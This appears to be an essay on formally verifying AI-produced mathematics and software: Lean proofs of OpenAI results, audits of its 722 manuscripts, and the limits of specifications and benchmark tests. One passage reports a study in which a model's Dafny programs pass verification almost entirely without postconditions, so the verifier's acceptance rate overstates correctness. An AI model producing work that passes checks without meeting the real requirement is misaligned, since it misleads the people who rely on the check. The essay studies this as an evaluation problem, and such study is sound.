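Kallel and El Louadi found that the complete Lean proofs OpenAI released with the ten August results take up 20.6 MB, 379 times as much as the statements. But the statements rely on 218 definitions that OpenAI's system wrote for the purpose, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. A theorem that a problem is hard for computers means little if its definition of "hard" is wrong. According to OpenAI's records, an AI agent reviewed the work.

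One of the ten results, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, led to a dispute that was still unresolved four weeks later. A critic argued that the groups in the proof don't satisfy a condition that the conjecture requires. The formal statement is 223 lines long, but judging it requires knowledge of both Lean and a specialized branch of algebra. It seems that reading the statement alone could settle the dispute, although Kallel and El Louadi think it could not. They report that the statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way, so the kernel has already confirmed that the groups satisfy it. Readers only need to check the other definitions.

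They also argue that no machine can ever take over this work. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, someone would need a formal version of the question, and would then have to ask whether that version is faithful, so at some point a person has to decide. This is convincing, but the person may not have much to read. If Mathlib has a standard definition, a model can prove that its own version is equivalent, and then nobody needs to study the new one.

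A proof can also be evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. Buzzard knows of nobody who has carefully checked the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, and he considers the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that they are right. The theorem claims that a list of groups is complete, so leaving out a group would probably make it false and therefore impossible to prove. A proof wouldn't reveal that a statement is too weak, since weaker statements are easier to prove.

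Lean can save a lot of expert time, but how much depends on the definitions. In the earlier example, experts with a perfect filter spent 2.5 hours reading each proof, so 1,000 hours yielded 400 valid results. Lean is close to a perfect filter, and it also lets experts skip the proofs. If auditing a statement takes 15 minutes, the same 1,000 hours cover 4,000 results, but if it takes a specialist 24 hours, they cover about 42. When a model makes 10,000 attempts at one theorem, someone has to audit the statement only once.

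### Verified software with almost nothing to prove

Programmers can use formal proofs too. They state what a program must do, and a verifier checks that it does so for every valid input. For a program that returns the largest number $r$ in a list $L$, the specification is:

$$r \in L \;\;\text{and}\;\; \forall x \in L: \; x \le r$$

A specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list must require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program that returns 100 meets only the second requirement, and one that returns 3 meets only the first. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification that requires only that the result is at least 0, so a program that always returns 0 passes verification.

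Vempaty and colleagues also measured how often verified code had no such requirement. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a published method. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, meaning no statement of what the result must be. Only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. On two harder sets of tasks, about 90% of accepted programs had no postcondition.

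The verifier did confirm some things, such as that the programs would eventually stop. Most of the code also worked, since 92.6% of attempts passed HumanEval's tests. But a reader who saw only the 99.1% would have thought the verifier had shown that the code worked. The example in the prompt also lacked a postcondition, so the result shows that the reported number can mislead, but it is only weak evidence of what models do when asked for a full specification.

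In Vempaty and colleagues' system, 11.5% of fully verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from translating the programs into another language. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them passed further checks on whether their specifications matched the task.

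### Tests are partial specifications

Most software has tests instead of proofs. As *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains, a test checks particular values, while a specification covers all valid inputs. For a program $f$:

$$\text{tests: } f(x_1) = y_1, \dots, f(x_k) = y_k \qquad\qquad \text{specification: } \forall x: \; S(x, f(x))$$

A test suite can accept wrong programs because it covers too little, or reject correct ones because it requires details the task didn't specify. For example, a task might ask for a program that refuses negative ages, while the test checks for the exact message "invalid age". A program that refuses them with the message "age must be positive" does what the task asked but fails the test.

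This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A score on such a benchmark partly measures how well a model guesses unstated requirements, and rewarding coding agents for passing the same tests would train them to guess those requirements.

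Tests also help check specifications. *VERINA* (2025) gives the example of a function that looks up position $k$ in a list, where the first position is 0. In a list of five items, $k$ can be at most 4, so the correct condition is that $k$ is less than the list's length. If a model writes "less than the length minus 1", testing $k = 4$ exposes the mistake because the condition rejects a valid position, and if it writes "less than the length plus 1", testing $k = 5$ exposes it because the condition accepts an invalid one. People who can't write a formal specification can often supply such examples, though they may not think of the one that would expose the mistake.

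### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, which an internal model had produced after attempting about 4,000 problems. OpenAI listed itself as the author and named no people. According to Liu, about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but a paper could have Lean code without Lean having checked its main result. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code and estimates that the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw it beside the paper could easily have assumed it did.

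A Lean proof can also differ from the written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result about fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written argument. In such a case, the Lean proof may show that the theorem is true but doesn't show that the written argument is valid, so someone who learns the method from the written argument could be learning a mistake.

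OpenAI left much of the checking to people outside the company, such as the developers of OSVerify, who found the mistakes in 11 of its preprints. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote that for many of the Lean proofs nobody had yet systematically run the basic tests, such as checking that the statement matches the paper, though he had no reason to expect failures.

A referee who spent 40 hours on each of about 360 unverified manuscripts would need 14,400 hours, or around seven years of full-time work. Many of the manuscripts are related, so the real figure would be lower. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman reports that OpenAI's models needed an average of three hours per result.

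### Is a certificate enough?

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected to formal verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that people trust a theorem because others read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. In their view, machine verifications never go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. On this account, attention and understanding are scarce, and a machine check does not provide them.

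"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) was too pessimistic about machine checks. Lipton (2019) passes on a colleague's complaint that the paper overreached, along with the observation that hardware designers now widely use verification.

Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority, because mathematicians don't know a theorem is true until they have convinced themselves. Most mathematicians already rely on authority for most theorems, though, and Lean is a better authority on validity than a tired referee. Someone who only wants to use a result doesn't need to understand its proof.

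Understanding matters more for deciding what to ask and noticing when an answer is odd. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a person who reads a proof line by line also checks, in passing, whether the definitions make sense. When a machine checks the proof instead, somebody has to check the definitions deliberately. They propose giving this job to a named person, with credit and, where possible, pay.

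The case for formal checking rests on its price as well as its reliability. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that for most software, bugs used to cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. AI makes proofs cheaper, and not only for large companies. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

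In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), some of Lean's strongest supporters, favor a large, coordinated effort but warn that formalizing everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage. One risk is badly chosen definitions, because later results will depend on them.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference is therefore asking authors to show that they understand their work. Experimental rules for 2027 limit each author to five submissions and require a video for each submission in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

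These rules make careless submissions do more harm to an author's reputation, and a short video may help a reviewer decide what to read closely. But a person can clearly explain a flawed proof. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences, so the rules have not kept the amount of reading down.

### What people can specify formally

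Formal checking works best when people can state exactly what counts as success. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* distinguishes programs that don't do what their specification requires from specifications that don't match what is needed in the world. A proof can rule out the first kind of failure but can't detect the second.

| Task | What a formal specification can cover | What people still have to judge |
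|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | The output contains the same items in order | Almost nothing |
| Proving a known conjecture | The whole statement, if good definitions exist | Whether the definitions are right |
| Writing encryption software | The program follows the chosen method | Whether attackers can do something the specification ignores |
| Calculating tax | The rules apply correctly to the figures | Whether the figures are true |
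| Analyzing an experiment | The error rate of a statistical test, under stated assumptions | Whether the data meet the assumptions |
| Setting economic policy | Some calculations | Whether the goals and the model of the economy are right |

Researchers are extending formal methods to more of these tasks. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, cite work on tax, law and medicine. Their own system translates students' proofs into Lean and shows the students its interpretation in ordinary language, because the feedback is useful only if the system formalized what the student meant. In statistics, *StatClaim* (2026) can certify a claim about a study's design, but users still have to trust that the formal definitions have the right statistical meaning.

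AI systems are especially hard to specify and verify. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current tools to verify usefully. The world the model acts in is also partly unknown, so nobody can list everything a safe action must avoid. For example, a company can prove that an agent never writes to a certain folder, but it can't prove that the agent does no harm, because it has no formal definition of harm.

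Missing information is another common difficulty. In *One note in three* (2026), a panel reviewing suspected errors in AI-written medical notes confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can compare a dose with the transcript of the appointment, but deciding whether a note leaves out something important takes medical judgment. The suspicions about omissions may also have been weaker.
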